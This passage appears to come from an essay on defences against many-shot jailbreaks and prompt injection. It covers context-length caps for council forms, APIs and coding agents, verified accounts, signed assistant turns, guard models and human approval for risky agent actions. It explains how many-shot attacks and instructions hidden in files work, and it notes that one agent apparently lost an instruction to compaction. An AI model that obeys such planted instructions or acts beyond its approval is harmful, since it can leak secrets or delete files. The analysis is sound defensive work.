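At most nine examples of 270 tokens would fit under the cap, so it would block nearly all of the serious many-shot attacks measured on Claude 2.0. It would also help a guard model that checks each message separately, because guards miss much less in short texts.

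A jailbreak of two or three sentences would still fit within the limit. The council can deal with many of these by checking the output, because the assistant only needs to produce questions about the form and answers to put in it. Software could reject everything else.

The cap would mainly inconvenience residents who paste in a long letter. The software should ask them for a shorter version, because cutting the letter silently could remove the detail that matters. It should also save each completed answer outside the conversation, so anyone who reaches the limit can continue without restarting the form.

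The provider of a general-purpose API can't know in advance whether a customer needs 500 tokens or 500,000. A low cap for everyone would shut out many customers who work with long contracts or large programs, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers flag only one request in 2,000. The model's full window is therefore a reasonable limit for established customers.

New accounts could have a lower limit until the provider has verified who owns them. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, an attacker could fit only 29 examples into a prompt, which would have greatly weakened the attack on Claude 2.0. The benefit would be smaller on newer models, which resist the attack better. New customers couldn't try the model on long documents until they passed the check, and some honest people can't or don't want to prove their identity. A determined attacker could buy a verified account or use a downloadable model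 instead.

Checking unverified customers' long requests more carefully would probably be better than blocking them. A probe like Google DeepMind's would interrupt about one legitimate long request in 80, whereas an 8,000-token cap would block all of them.

A provider could also limit only the number of assistant messages that its own model didn't write. It might accept 20 sample replies from a developer and require a signature on any others to show that its model wrote them. That would weaken the standard many-shot attack without preventing a user from submitting a 300-page contract. An attacker could still paste the examples into a single message, so the provider would also need a guard model.

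A cap on everything a coding agent reads would be a poor choice for an agent that works with strangers' files. Coding agents fail many more tasks when their context window is small, and the most worrying attack, an instruction hidden in a file, may be only one sentence long and so fit within the cap.

A narrower limit could cover only text from outside the project, such as web pages, bug reports and newly downloaded packages. A reasonable allowance would be 8,000 tokens of this text at a time, with the software clearing old portions before adding new ones. The programmer's own code and instructions could use the rest of the window. If a stranger's file contained hundreds of harmful examples, the window would then hold no more than 29 of them at a time.

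With this limit, the agent would have to read a 100,000-token file in 13 portions, and might miss connections between distant parts. Its notes on the file would have to count towards the limit too, or the stranger's text could build up again there. The software would also need a rule for which files to trust. In an open-source project, strangers may have written most of the code, so it would make sense to exempt files that the project's maintainers have reviewed.

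None of this stops the hidden sentence, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do. OWASP recommends tighter caps on tool use and outgoing requests for agents that handle untrusted content. Those caps can contain an out-of-control agent, but a single outgoing request is enough to leak a password. After reading a stranger's text, the agent should therefore need the programmer's approval to contact a new address, install a package or delete files.

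The programmer would face some interruptions, but the agent would keep nearly all of its context window. The software should enforce the approval rule outside the model, because compaction can remove an instruction, as it apparently did with Summer Yue's agent.
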